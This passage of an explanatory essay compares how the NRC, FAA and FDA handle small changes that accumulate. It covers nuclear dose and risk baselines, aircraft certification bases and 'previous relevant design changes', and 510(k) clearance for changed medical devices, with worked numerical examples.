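For a fuel handling accident, the guideline of 75 rem limits the second increase. The first full increase, from 25 to 52.5 rem, stays below the guideline. A second full increase of 24.75 rem would raise the dose to 77.25 rem, so the licensee can add only 22.5 rem. In total, the licensee can add 50 rem before it needs approval, however many changes it makes.

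This protection depends on the accident. For a ruptured steam generator tube, the review plan also covers a case in which radioactive iodine in the coolant rose sharply before the tube broke. According to the NRC, the acceptance value for that case is the full 300 rem, so only the shrinking allowance limits a series of increases.

The NRC had licensed some plants with calculated doses already above the guideline values, and their operators feared that they could not raise the dose at all without approval. The NRC largely accepted that they could not, but it treats a difference of about 0.1 rem as within the uncertainty of the calculation. A plant at 77 rem could therefore go to 77.1 without approval, but not to 77.2. The Nuclear Energy Institute defines a minimal increase for such plants as 0.1 rem or less. It applies the current guideline values to every plant, including those that the NRC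 never licensed against them.

It isn't clear whether a plant that has gone to 77.1 rem, and updated its analysis, could then add another 0.1 rem. The NRC's example could mean that reaching 77.2 rem requires approval, or only that a single step of 0.2 rem is too big. If repeated steps are possible, the cap would not stop the calculated dose at these plants from rising through successive changes, although fifty changes would add only 5 rem.

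### Three designs compared

The NRC's rule combines a moving baseline with a fixed cap, at least where a guideline value exists. With a fixed baseline, the 10% would always refer to the original margin of 275 rem, and the licensee would have to add up the effects of all changes since the last full review. The licensee could make any number of changes that together raised the dose by up to 27.5 rem, but would need approval for any further increase.

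The table gives the highest thyroid dose a licensee could reach without approval under each design, starting from 25 rem and making each change as large as the design allows.

| Design | After one change (rem) | After two (rem) | After seven (rem) | What it protects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving baseline: 10% of the remaining margin each time | 52.5 | 77.25 | about 168 | The limit of 300 rem, which the dose approaches but never reaches |
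| Moving baseline with a fixed cap of 75 rem | 52.5 | 75 | 75 | The 225 rem between the cap and the limit |
| Fixed baseline: 10% of the original margin in total | 52.5 | 52.5 | 52.5 | Nine tenths of the margin that the plant had at its last full review |

The fixed baseline is the strictest design for this plant, but the cap is stricter for any plant that starts above 50 rem. If the dose starts at 60 rem, for example, a fixed baseline alone would allow an increase of 24 rem, to 84, while the cap would limit the dose to 75. The two designs give the same result for a plant that starts at 50 rem, and the fixed baseline is stricter below that.

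A cap ignores where a plant began, so a plant that starts at 5 rem can give up 70 rem of its margin, while one that starts at 70 can give up only 5. That is reasonable if the aim is to limit the dose to the public, because 75 rem does the same harm whatever the plant's calculated dose was ten years earlier. A fixed baseline makes more sense if the concern is that the plant has drifted from the one the regulator reviewed. It also takes more work, because the licensee has to calculate the total effect of decades of changes, using the same method for the original plant and the modified one. A regulator could adopt both, in which case the plant that started at 25 rem would be limited to 52.5 and the one that started at 60 would be limited to 75.

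### When an improvement counts against the licensee

A moving baseline can fall as well as rise, and some commenters in 1998 thought this was unfair. They pointed out that a change might exceed the 10% allowance only because an earlier change had lowered the dose.

Suppose a plant has a calculated dose of 60 rem, and the licensee cuts it to 25 rem with a better filter. Some years later, the licensee wants to make a change that would bring the dose back to 60 rem. The change needs approval, although the plant once ran with that dose, because the increase of 35 rem exceeds the allowance of 27.5 rem. The allowance has grown from 24 rem because the plant is now further from the limit. But the highest dose the licensee can reach in one step without approval has fallen from 75 rem, the guideline value, to 52.5 rem.

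The NRC recorded this complaint in the final rule but did not answer it directly. It said it had taken the comments on doses into account, and it based the allowance on the "current calculated dose values", which the Nuclear Energy Institute takes from "the most up-to-date analyses of record". So once the licensee has included the better filter in its analysis, the baseline is 25 rem.

A licensee might avoid this by leaving the better filter out of the analysis and keeping the old one as a bounding assumption. The calculated dose then stays at 60 rem, and going back to an ordinary filter would not increase it. So the rule may give licensees a reason to keep some improvements out of their calculations.

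The commenters had a point, because a rule about safety shouldn't discourage people from making a plant safer. But if the baseline stayed at 60 rem, the licensee could give up the whole benefit of the filter without any review, or use it to offset a deterioration somewhere else. The moving baseline prevents the licensee from giving up the whole gain in one step, although two separate changes, of 20 and 15 rem, could still eliminate it.

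### The rule in current dose units

The separate limits for the thyroid and the whole body come from an older way of measuring dose. Newer analyses use the total effective dose equivalent (TEDE), a single measure that combines the dose from radiation outside the body with the doses to organs from radioactive material inside it. In 1999 the NRC gave 25 rem TEDE as the figure for future applications.

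Licensees of existing plants can also change over by adopting what the NRC calls the alternative source term, a newer set of assumptions about the radioactive material that an accident releases. The Nuclear Energy Institute tells licensees who do so to apply the dose test in TEDE, using the limits in 10 CFR 50.67, which took effect in January 2000.

The arithmetic is the same for a limit of 25 rem TEDE. From a starting dose of 2.5 rem, the first full step adds 2.25 rem, and seven full steps bring the dose to about 14.2 rem, using just over half of the margin. The tolerance for plants above a guideline value doesn't scale with the limit. It is 0.1 rem, which is one part in 3,000 of the old thyroid limit but one part in 250 of a 25 rem limit, and the institute's draft has no separate figure for TEDE.

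The NRC endorsed the revised NEI 96-07 again in June 2021, in the third revision of its Regulatory Guide 1.187. The guide clarifies the main text of NEI 96-07 on accidents of a different type and changes of method, but does not change the dose test. The NRC warns licensees to check that an example in the guidance fits their own circumstances before relying on it.

The dose criteria would also remain under the NRC's proposal of July 2026, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). Comments on the proposal were due by 31 August. The proposed freedom to change methods could still affect how much room a licensee has below a dose guideline. If a more exact method gave 60 rem where the old one gave 70, the room below a guideline of 75 rem would grow from 5 rem to 15, with no change to the plant.

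## Nuclear plants: keeping a running total of risk

Under 50.59, a licensee compares each change with the plant as it now stands, and nobody has to add the changes up. The NRC gives some attention to the total when a licensee asks it to approve a change and supports the request with a risk calculation. Regulatory Guide 1.174, first issued in 1998, describes the method. The latest version as of February 2026 was the third revision, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), according to the NRC's list of guides, *Power Reactors (Division 1)*.

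The guide applies to license amendments and exemptions at light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as coolant. It doesn't cover changes that licensees make without approval. Licensees don't have to use it, though NRC staff may ask for risk information if a request goes beyond what they already accept.

A licensee that follows the guide has to show that the change complies with the regulations or comes with a request for an exemption. The change must also be consistent with defence in depth and leave sufficient safety margins. Any increase in risk must be small, and the running total is part of this condition. The licensee must monitor the results.

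### Two measures of risk

The guide expresses core damage frequency per reactor year, or one reactor operating for one year. Large early release frequency covers only accidents in which radioactive material escapes the containment rapidly, before measures such as evacuation can take effect, and could soon sicken or kill people nearby.

Both figures come from a probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts list the events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe, and follow each one through possible equipment failures and operator errors. They then add up the frequencies of the sequences that end in core damage or a large early release.

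The NRC uses core damage frequency as a stand-in for a person's risk of dying of cancer years after an accident, and large early release frequency as a stand-in for the risk of dying soon after one. The agency's safety goals limit these risks to 0.1% of the other risks the public faces.

### How much a change may add

The frequencies are easier to compare per million reactor years. On that scale, the NRC's guidelines are:

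| Increase in core damage frequency | Increase in large early release frequency | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 ("very small") | Less than 0.1 | Considers it even without a calculation of the plant's total |
| 1 to 10 | 0.1 to 1 | Considers it only if the plant's total is below 100 for core damage and 10 for large early releases |
| More than 10 | More than 1 | Does not normally consider it |

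A total of 100 per million means one core damage accident in 10,000 reactor years. A plant at 20 per million and a plant at 85 can both ask for an increase of up to 10. Above 100, a plant can normally ask only for a very small increase. If its total may be considerably above 100, the NRC wants the licensee to concentrate on reducing it. The allowance therefore drops in one step at 100, unlike the allowance for accident doses, which shrinks gradually as the dose approaches its limit.

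The agency describes the lines between the categories as "intentionally blurry". It reviews a request more closely as the figures approach a line, and a licensee whose figures are slightly over the line can argue that its calculation was too cautious. Licensees that approve their own changes under a risk-informed programme don't have this leeway, and have to treat a change that exceeds the guidelines as a failure or take it to the NRC.

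The NRC chose to allow only small increases in risk because the calculations are uncertain and new safety problems keep appearing, even in a mature industry. In theory, it could have let licensees drop measures they didn't need for "adequate protection", the level of safety that the agency must ensure whatever it costs.

### Which earlier changes count

The NRC expects the decision process to "track and consider the cumulative effect" of changes, including those that reduce risk, where figures are available. Ideally, the licensee's risk model already includes the earlier changes. The model should represent the plant as built and operated, so it should also include relevant changes made under 50.59 without NRC approval.

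The model can lag behind the plant, so the licensee should send the NRC a list of changes that it has submitted for approval but not yet added to the model. For each change, the licensee gives the calculated effect on both frequencies, names the equipment and procedures involved, and describes any non-numerical arguments, compensating measures and monitoring results. Listing earlier changes that reduced risk is optional.

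Once a change is in the model, it no longer has to be on the list. The baseline then includes the change, as it does under 50.59, and the new total doesn't show how much of the risk came from changes. The NRC asks for the cumulative effect of previous changes, and the trend in both frequencies, when a request comes close to the guidelines or slightly exceeds them. The guide's numbers apply to the current request and to the plant's total, but it has no numerical limit on the sum of increases that the agency approved separately.

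### Increases and reductions in one request

A licensee can also combine several changes in one request. The NRC prefers them to be related, for example by affecting the same system, but it doesn't rule out unrelated ones. If any of the changes increases risk, the licensee has to calculate the effect of each change and the combined effect. Two increases of 0.9 per million each count as very small, but they exceed the limit for that category if the licensee submits them together.

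Reductions in risk can offset increases, but the package of changes shouldn't increase the risk from accident sequences that are already significant, make minor ones significant, or create significant new ones. A licensee also shouldn't offset a higher risk from a fairly likely event, such as a ruptured steam generator tube, with a lower risk from an unlikely one, such as an earthquake.

If the licensee later alters part of an approved package, it has to check whether the rest is still acceptable. Without this check, a licensee could install an improvement to justify weakening something else, and then remove the improvement a few years later in a separate request.

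### Twenty very small changes

Suppose that a plant has a core damage frequency of 20 per million reactor years, and the licensee makes twenty changes that each add 0.9. (The figures are invented, and the example assumes that the effects simply add up.)

| Changes so far | Sum of the increases | How the NRC would treat the sum as one request | Plant's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | Very small | 20.9 |
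| 2 | 1.8 | Considered if the total is below 100 | 21.8 |
| 11 | 9.9 | Considered if the total is below 100 | 29.9 |
| 12 | 10.8 | Not normally considered | 30.8 |
| 20 | 18.0 | Not normally considered | 38.0 |

Each of the twenty changes is very small on its own. Together they add nearly twice the largest increase the NRC would normally consider, raising the core damage frequency from once in 50,000 reactor years to about once in 26,000. Yet this is still far below once in 10,000, so someone who checked only the total would see no problem.

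A reviewer has a good chance of noticing this series. An increase of 0.9 is so close to the threshold that the NRC would probably ask about the earlier changes, and it could refuse to approve more. Sixty changes of 0.3 would add the same 18 per million but attract less attention.

A plant that started at 85 per million would pass 100 with the seventeenth change. That wouldn't automatically stop the series, because the guideline is weaker than a fixed cap and the NRC can still consider very small increases above 100.

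Adding the separate effects of changes can also understate their total. Suppose an event that happens once in 100 years leads to core damage only if two independent pumps both fail, and each pump fails once in 100 attempts. The core damage frequency from this event is 1 per million years. One change raises the first pump's failure rate to 1.9%, and another does the same to the second pump. Either change alone adds 0.9 per million years, but together they add 2.6. If the licensee updates the model after the first change, the second adds 1.7 and no longer counts as very small. If the licensee only lists the first change and adds the two separate results, it gets 1.8 and misses the interaction. The NRC warns that such effects are sometimes difficult to model.

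### Why the NRC kept these figures out of 50.59

In 1999 the NRC refused to use the guide's figures in 50.59, partly because the guide covers more severe accidents than 50.59 does. The NRC had also developed the guide for changes that its staff review and approve, and it was unsure whether the figures would suit facilities other than operating power reactors. It thought that using risk models in 50.59 would require more fundamental changes to the rule. However, it left room for numerical guidance and planned to consider using the ranges for accident-starting events in its new oversight process.

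Because the guide and 50.59 cover different accidents, the same change can rate very differently under each. Suppose an accident happens once in 10,000 years, and the safety systems fail to prevent core damage in one of every 1,000 such accidents. The accident then contributes 0.1 per million years to the core damage frequency. If a change makes the accident ten times as frequent, its contribution rises to 1 per million years, an increase of 0.9, which is very small by the guide's standard. Under 50.59, the same change would far exceed the industry's 10% guideline for accident frequency, so the licensee would need approval.

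The July 2026 proposal for 50.59 would set the limit for a single change at half the guide's "very small" limit and use the guide's limit of 100 per million for cumulative core damage risk. The 1999 objection about staff review still matters. Under the guide, a reviewer can refuse a change because of the trend, even if the change's own figure is acceptable, but if a change needs no approval, the licensee would have to judge the trend in its own changes.

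### What the models leave out

The total includes only the accidents that analysts have put into the model. In a report uploaded in 2019 but written earlier, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, criticised plant risk studies for considering only damage to the reactor core, although used fuel in storage pools is also a serious hazard. Core damage frequency still excludes pool accidents by definition, so a change that affected only the pool could make an accident there more likely without increasing the total.

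The group also complained that the NRC set no minimum standards for the calculations. This objection is weaker now, because the NRC endorses an engineering standard for models of reactors at power and has guidance on peer review. In 2018, standards for reactors at low power or shut down were still being developed.

The guidelines assume that a model covers all hazards and operating modes, but many models don't. A licensee can then argue that the missing parts wouldn't affect the decision, and the argument has to be more convincing the closer the plant's estimated risk is to the guideline limits. The included parts also differ in quality. Analysts often use more cautious assumptions for less important hazards because a detailed analysis isn't worth the effort, so the total may combine a realistic estimate for one hazard with a deliberately high one for another.

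The NRC acknowledges that nobody can yet calculate directly how an organisation's performance affects the risk. A plant could therefore go through a series of reorganisations like those at the Ministry of Defence before the loss of the Nimrod without any change in its calculated core damage frequency.

### When the model changes and the plant does not

Suppose a plant's modeled core damage frequency is 70 per million, of which 40 comes from a rough and cautious estimate for fires. A more detailed study reduces the fire estimate to 10, so the total falls to 40. The room below 100 has doubled from 30 to 60, although the plant has not changed. If the licensee instead added earthquakes to the original model and they contributed 35, the total would rise to 105, and the licensee could normally request only very small increases.

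Both updates may be improvements, but they make the trend hard to interpret. Suppose the licensee made the twenty changes in the same years as the fire study. The reported total would fall from 70 to 58, and the plant would appear safer. If the licensee applied the new model to the original plant as well, it would see a rise from 40 to 58.

The NRC expects licensees to have procedures for correcting earlier decisions when the analyses behind them change or turn out to be wrong. It doesn't ask them to recalculate the original plant's risk with each new model. Comparing the original and current plants using the same model would give the best evidence of how much risk approved changes have added, but no NRC, industry or academic study of this kind is easy to find. The invented examples illustrate what the guidelines permit, and real plants may have added far less risk or reduced their risk overall.

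### The conditions without a number

Because a model can't include failures that nobody has foreseen, the NRC makes defence in depth a separate condition. The licensee has to consider how well the plant avoids disturbances, prevents core damage when one occurs, contains radioactive material if the core is damaged, and protects the public from any release. A change shouldn't significantly weaken any of these layers, even if it hardly raises the total risk.

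Suppose a licensee wants to replace a pump's automatic start with an instruction to the operators. The model will show almost no increase in risk if the analysts assume that operators nearly always follow the instruction in time. The licensee must still justify relying on people instead of equipment. It must also check that a change doesn't let a single cause disable several pieces of equipment at once.

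The condition on safety margins is more traditional. The plant must still meet the engineering codes and the acceptance limits in its safety analysis, or the licensee must propose revised limits that leave enough room for uncertainty.

Small changes can also erode defence in depth, because the licensee compares each layer with its condition just before the change. A series of reductions could pass if no single one were significant. The lower limit is that each layer must still give an acceptable level of defence and the plant must still meet the intent of its design criteria. But "acceptable" is not defined by a number, so somebody has to notice when a layer has become too weak.

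Monitoring can reveal some of what the calculations missed. At this stage, the NRC worries most about changes that affect a large class of equipment. If a licensee tests hundreds of valves less often, many of them could deteriorate unnoticed at the same time. The NRC therefore expects licensees to introduce changes more slowly when the effects are uncertain, and wants them to track failure trends so that they can correct a decline early. Licensees keep the monitoring results on site for inspection and don't have to report them routinely, but they should include a summary in later requests if the model doesn't yet reflect the change.

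## Aircraft: counting all previous relevant design changes

Under 50.59, the effect of a change determines whether the NRC reviews it in advance. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, has to approve every major change to an aircraft design. The size of the change instead helps determine which edition of the safety requirements it has to meet.

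A manufacturer with a new aircraft needs a type certificate, the FAA's approval of the design. To get one, it must show that the design meets the airworthiness requirements in force when it applied, and these become the certification basis. The FAA keeps amending its requirements, but the certification basis of an existing design normally stays the same. An airliner from 1985 could therefore still be built decades later under the requirements of the early 1980s. If the manufacturer then wants to lengthen the fuselage, someone has to decide whether the longer aircraft may keep the old certification basis.

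Under 14 CFR 21.101, a design change to an aircraft and every area it affects must by default meet the latest requirements. The applicant can keep older requirements if the change isn't "significant". When deciding whether a change is significant, the FAA considers it in context with "all previous relevant design changes".

### Why the FAA rewrote the rule in 2000

The FAA set out the history in the Federal Register (2000), the US government's official journal, when it adopted this test. Before the early 1940s, a manufacturer that wanted to fit a different engine had to apply for a new type certificate and meet the current requirements. This was not a great burden while the requirements hardly changed. Once they began to change quickly, the FAA's predecessor required a new certificate only for extensive design changes. For smaller ones, the manufacturer could keep the old certification basis.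 The regulator could impose later requirements if the old ones didn't cover a novel feature, but not simply to make the aircraft safer.

New designs also became very expensive, so manufacturers kept existing ones in production and changed them. By 2000, some aircraft in production had evolved from 25-year-old models. Each model differed little from the one before, but the latest could differ considerably from the first. The FAA didn't claim that these aircraft were unsafe, since in practice they had features that addressed the intent of most current requirements. When the FAA later amended the rule in *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (Federal Register, 2012), it recalled that "incremental design approval changes accumulated into significant differences from the original product".

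Changed aircraft also seemed to have an unfair competitive advantage over new designs, which had to meet later standards. Some commenters accused the FAA of regulating trade. The agency acknowledged that concern about this advantage had helped start its work on the rule, but it justified the rule on safety grounds.

The rule's main effect was to reverse the burden of argument. The FAA previously had to show why a later requirement should apply, but since the rule became mandatory for airliners in December 2001, the applicant has had to show why it shouldn't.

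### The baseline and the earlier changes

The FAA's *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016), advisory circular AC 21.101-1B, explains the assessment step by step. Applicants don't have to use this method, but those who do must follow all of it.

The applicant first identifies the baseline product, which is one specific configuration of the aircraft. It can include modifications the FAA has approved over the years, or be a future version that the applicant expects to be approved before the proposed change. The baseline can therefore move over time, and the applicant has some choice over it. The model name is irrelevant because manufacturers choose names for business reasons.

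Next, the applicant gathers the previous relevant design changes, which are those whose effects accumulate. The FAA's examples are successive increases in thrust, weight or fuselage length. The applicant includes changes made since the certification basis was last upgraded for the area the new change affects.

The first edition of the circular, *Advisory Material for the Establishment of the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical* (2001), covered only airliners and was less exact. In it, the FAA told applicants to take previous changes and their certification bases into account. The stated aim was that a manufacturer making a significant change in small steps should reach a similar level of safety to one making the whole change at once.

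The starting point for counting design changes works much like a fixed baseline. Unlike a change at a nuclear plant, an aircraft change still counts in later comparisons until the affected area meets newer requirements.

The count can also go back further for one requirement than for another. In a hypothetical example from the FAA, a manufacturer develops the X-100 airliner into the X-200 and then the X-300. An exception let the X-200 keep the X-100's version of the damage tolerance requirements, which concern how well a structure copes with cracks and other damage. The X-300 kept that version too. An applicant who wants to change the X-300's structure has to count the changes relevant to damage tolerance that produced the X-200 and X-300, even if the aircraft meets newer requirements in other respects.

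The UK's Civil Aviation Authority wanted the comparison to start from the original design, but the FAA chose the latest certification basis. The difference is small for an area that has since met newer requirements, because the applicant has already had to prove that area safe again. But the British proposal would have taken the design's whole history into account.

### Three tests for a significant change

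A change is automatically significant if it meets at least one of three tests:

- The aircraft no longer has the same general configuration, for example because it has a longer fuselage.
- The principles of construction are different, for example because the main structure is now composite and not metal.
- The assumptions behind the baseline product's certification no longer hold, for example because an unpressurised cabin is now pressurised.

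The tests apply to the aircraft as a whole. A new construction method for one component isn't significant if it affects only that component. At the other extreme, a change is "substantial" if most of the existing evidence no longer applies to the aircraft, as when a high-wing design becomes a low-wing one. The applicant then needs a new type certificate. A series of smaller changes can also make a new certificate necessary.

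Minor changes, which have no appreciable effect on airworthiness, are automatically not significant, so a series of only minor changes would never be tested for significance. However, the words "all previous relevant design changes" seem broad enough to include minor changes once a major change follows.

The applicant also sorts the proposed changes into groups. A manufacturer may need to lengthen the fuselage to carry more passengers, and the added weight may require more thrust. The FAA judges these changes together. If the manufacturer modernises the cockpit at the same time, the FAA judges that separately, because the aircraft could carry the extra passengers without it.

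The assessment mostly adds up changes of the same kind or with the same purpose, which limits what it can find. Counting earlier changes would probably have missed the danger on the Nimrod, because the air-conditioning pack and the refuelling system had different purposes. The duty to identify every affected area would have been more likely to reveal it. The FAA notes that a new fuel tank can make the entire fuel system an affected area, including unaltered tanks. An engineer who traced the Nimrod's fuel in the same way might have found the hot duct.

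In 2012 the FAA narrowed the wording of the rule. The old text required applicants to show that the "changed product", literally the entire aircraft, met the requirements. The new text refers to the change and the areas it affects. Transport Canada, the Canadian regulator, feared that people would now judge multiple changes one at a time. The FAA replied in *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) that it had limited only what an applicant has to prove. Whether a change is significant still depends on the whole product and on all previous relevant changes.

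### Three weight increases

In the 2016 circular, the FAA gives the example of an applicant who wants to increase an aircraft's weight by 5%. Earlier increases of 4% and 3% did not change the certification basis, so the applicant has to treat the proposal as an increase of about 12%.

The FAA doesn't classify this example, but in Appendix A, which lists typical changes, it treats an increase of more than 10% in an airliner's design weight as significant. The higher loads invalidate the assumptions behind the original certification, and the applicant has to prove the structure, performance and handling again. If the aircraft in the example is an airliner, the three increases are significant by this standard only when added together.

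The result depends on when the certification basis was last upgraded. Suppose the 3% increase came first and the 4% increase second. The totals below are slightly higher than simple sums because each later increase applies to an aircraft that is already heavier.

| Last upgrade for the affected area | Increases that count | Total | Above 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before all three increases | 3%, 4% and 5% | 12.5% | Yes |
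| With the 3% increase | 4% and 5% | 9.2% | No |
| With the 4% increase | 5% | 5% | No |

Two increases of 5% already exceed the threshold. The nuclear industry's 10% guide for accident frequency is much looser, because it applies to each increase separately.

An aircraft's total weight increase can exceed 10%. Once the affected areas meet the latest requirements, the count restarts at zero and the manufacturer can add more weight on the same terms. This can continue until the FAA decides that the design needs a new type certificate.

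### One project in several applications

Appendix A also classifies a redesign of an airliner's floor structure as not significant by itself, but significant as part of a conversion from passengers to cargo. A company that wanted to keep the older requirements for the floor might apply to redesign the floor first, and to add the cargo door a year later.

Under section 5.13 of the circular, an applicant who plans a change in stages should tell the FAA about all the stages in the first application, and the FAA classifies the project by everything needed to complete it. If the FAA determines that an application is part of a sequence of related changes, it re-evaluates the significance and certification basis of the whole group.

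The company in the example would gain nothing on the door, because Appendix A lists a new main-deck cargo door as a significant change by itself. The company could gain only on the floor, and the re-evaluation seems designed to prevent that. The FAA doesn't explain in section 5.13 what happens to aircraft already flying with a floor approved under the older requirements.

To apply this section, the FAA has to know or suspect that separate applications serve one purpose. But previous changes, such as three weight increases, add up whether or not the applicant planned them together.

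Earlier design changes also add up when different companies made them. An airline or an engineering firm can modify an aircraft under a supplemental type certificate, which approves a change without altering the manufacturer's own certificate. The FAA included these certificates in the rule in 2000 so that manufacturers couldn't use them to avoid later requirements. The American airlines' association asked for an exemption, arguing that the extra work wouldn't improve airworthiness. The FAA refused, but acknowledged that airlines and independent firms would need data about the aircraft to judge whether a change was significant. Getting that data could be the hardest part of the assessment for a firm that didn't make the earlier changes.

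### When the standards move and the design does not

A design can fall short of current requirements even if nobody changes it, because the FAA keeps revising them. None of the eight criteria in 50.59 covers the equivalent problem at a nuclear plant. Under 21.101, as adopted in 2000, the FAA considers "all related revisions to the applicable regulations" as well as all previous relevant design changes. It explained in the Federal Register that an amendment can reflect an important change of emphasis. If the FAA has amended the requirements for an area affected by a design change, the assumptions behind the old certification may no longer be valid. In its 2001 circular, the FAA likewise told applicants to consider how far the regulations differed from the original certification basis.

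On this reading, a modification that was insignificant in one decade could be significant in the next. Suppose a manufacturer wants to add 6% to an airliner's weight. If the structural requirements haven't changed since the original certification, the manufacturer can probably keep the old certification basis. If the FAA has since thoroughly rewritten those requirements, the same 6% deserves a closer look, because the old assumptions about loads may be out of date.

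In the 2016 circular, by contrast, the FAA tells applicants to focus on how the change affects the existing aircraft, and it forbids classifying a change as significant because of "the importance of a later amendment level". The two positions are compatible if a revision can prompt a review of the old assumptions but can't by itself make a change significant. Revisions would then have little influence on the classification.

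Instead, the FAA deals with outdated standards in a later step, where it checks whether the proposed certification basis is adequate, even for changes that aren't significant. Suppose a company installs a flight-critical electronic display in an airliner whose certification basis contains no lightning requirements. The FAA will apply the later lightning requirements, even though the change remains "not significant". This step fills gaps where the old requirements are missing or inadequate, but it does less where they were adequate and the FAA has since improved them.

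### Keeping the older requirements

Even after a significant change, much of an aircraft can keep its old certification basis, because areas that the change doesn't affect are exempt from later standards. The UK regulator objected that this would allow outdated standards to continue indefinitely, and it wanted a point beyond which a changed aircraft had to meet newer ones. Another commenter suggested a review every ten years for aircraft still in production. The FAA saw no need to review unaffected areas. It also argued that imposing later standards on them could be unreasonably expensive, and could reduce safety if the redesign caused unforeseen problems.

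In the affected areas, the applicant can keep an older requirement if the latest one would not "contribute materially" to safety. For example, if a short new section of fuselage has the same seats and luggage bins as the rest of the cabin, applying a newer standard to those few rows may achieve little. The applicant can also use service history to argue that the existing design is about as safe as the latest requirements would make it.

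Service history is weak evidence about rare failures, as the Nimrod showed. Suppose a new requirement addresses a fault that causes one accident in 10 million flying hours. A fleet with that fault has about an 82% chance of flying 2 million hours without such an accident. The FAA doesn't accept a design's service history if it wrote the new requirement to correct a deficiency in that design. When a commenter worried that an older version of an aircraft could benefit from the good record of a newer one, the agency replied that only the older version's own record would count.

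The applicant can also claim that compliance is impractical, meaning that its cost would be out of proportion to the gain in safety. The company's size and finances don't matter, and the cost of updating drawings isn't a sufficient reason.

More than half of the roughly 90 comments on the proposed rule concerned small aircraft and the firms that modify them. Several organisations warned that owners would stop improving old aircraft if each improvement brought newer and more expensive requirements. The FAA disagreed, but made an exception for aircraft of up to 6,000 pounds and for non-turbine helicopters of up to 3,000 pounds. For these, the existing certification basis applies unless the FAA finds that a later requirement should.

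Because of the exceptions, one aircraft's certification basis can include requirements from several decades. But an exception doesn't restart the count, as the X-300 shows. The requirement stays at its old level, so the earlier changes still count when the next change is assessed.

An upgrade, on the other hand, isn't always permanent. The FAA describes an airliner whose original certification basis doesn't include a newer requirement to test seats under crash loads. A company installs a cabin that meets this requirement because the operator needs it. Later, a new owner with different needs replaces the cabin. If the replacement isn't a significant change, it only has to meet the original certification basis, provided the FAA considers that adequate, so the new seats don't have to meet the newer requirement.

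### How often the count changes the result

Before the rule took effect, the FAA estimated how often it would make a difference. It drew a random sample of 250 projects from 13,448 applications to change a design, all from 1994 or later. Experienced certification staff then judged how the new rule would have affected each project. For 227 of them, the records contained enough information:

| Expected result | Share of projects |
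|---|---|
| The change is not significant | 49.3% |
| An exception applies, because the latest requirements would add little safety or be impractical | 9.7% |
| Later requirements apply, and compliance costs rise by less than 10% | 36.1% |
| Later requirements apply, and compliance costs rise by 10% to 25% | 3.5% |
| Later requirements apply, and compliance costs rise by more than 25% | 1.3% |

Later requirements would have applied to about 41% of the projects, usually at a modest cost. This is hard to reconcile with the European manufacturers' claim that few changes in a product's life are really significant. The manufacturers may have been thinking mainly of their own products, while the sample also included many modifications by small firms.

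But these figures are a forecast, and they don't separate changes that were significant on their own from those that were significant only when added to earlier ones. To find out how often counting earlier changes alters the classification, the FAA would have to classify each change twice, once with its predecessors and once without. Even then, finding few differences could mean either that the counting rarely matters or that it works well as a deterrent, since a manufacturer that knows its weight increases will be added together may decide to meet the latest requirements from the start.

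## Medical devices: comparison with the last cleared version

In the United States, nearly all moderate-risk medical devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer notifies the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling the device, and the FDA clears it if it is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate device.

A manufacturer that changes a cleared device has to decide whether the change needs a new clearance by comparing the changed device with its own last cleared version, counting everything altered since then. If the change needs a new clearance, the FDA compares the changed device with a predicate. The first comparison works well against the accumulation of small changes, but the second can undo much of that protection because each newly cleared device can become the predicate for the next.

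### When a change needs a new clearance

Under 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), a manufacturer must submit a new 510(k) for a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or for a major change in its intended use. The FDA explains how to apply this test in *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) and a companion guide, *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017). Neither guide is binding, so a manufacturer can use another method that satisfies the regulation. The FDA issued its first guide in 1997 because it and manufacturers sometimes disagreed about what "major" and "significant" meant.

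A device manufacturer needs clearance for a significant change whether it makes the device better or worse, while a nuclear licensee needs approval under most of the 50.59 criteria only if a change makes something worse. The FDA gives the example of a stent that holds a bile duct open. If the manufacturer thickens the wire so that the stent breaks less often, it probably has to submit a new 510(k). This requirement is reasonable because a thicker wire could affect safety in other ways, but the manufacturer has to wait for clearance to sell a stent with a known improvement.

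The manufacturer starts with a risk assessment to decide whether the change creates a new risk or significantly alters an existing one, for example by moving it from "tolerable" to "unacceptable". It has to decide this before considering any new protective measures. In another of the FDA's examples, customers complain that a device heats fluid too slowly, and the manufacturer fits a more powerful heater. Because the hotter fluid could cause worse burns, the manufacturer needs a new clearance even if it adds controls that bring the risk of burns back to an acceptable level.

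If the assessment suggests that no new 510(k) is necessary, the manufacturer confirms this with its routine tests and reconsiders the decision if the results are unexpected. A change that could significantly affect safety needs clearance even if the device passes every test.

A security patch that does nothing else usually needs no new clearance, and neither does a software correction that only restores the device to its cleared specification. A new stent diameter between the smallest and largest cleared sizes can also go ahead without one if the earlier 510(k) showed that those two sizes were the worst cases. In the FDA's example, a stent 2 mm wider than the largest cleared size needs a new 510(k). The cleared range works like a bounding assumption in a nuclear safety analysis.

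A manufacturer that decides against a new submission records its reasons in what the industry calls a letter to file. The FDA doesn't see this document in advance, although its investigators can ask for it. The agency wants enough explanation for an outsider to follow the decision, which a flowchart marked "yes" and "no" doesn't provide. The 2017 guides cite quality rules that the FDA replaced on 2 February 2026 with rules based on the international standard ISO 13485. The FDA has added a note to the general guide telling manufacturers to check the new rules.

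### Separately and together

When a manufacturer makes several changes at once, the FDA tells it to assess each change separately, "as well as in aggregate", which addresses a problem that the NRC only partly solved. The separate assessments should reveal a deterioration masked by an improvement, and the aggregate assessment should reveal small deteriorations that add up to a large one.

Manufacturers also have to assess different kinds of change together. For example, a new manufacturing process may require a different grade of steel and looser dimensions, so the manufacturer has to answer the questions on both materials and design. Software and hardware changes also have to be evaluated together, although the FDA covers them in separate guides. If either guide indicates that a new 510(k) is needed, the company probably has to submit one.

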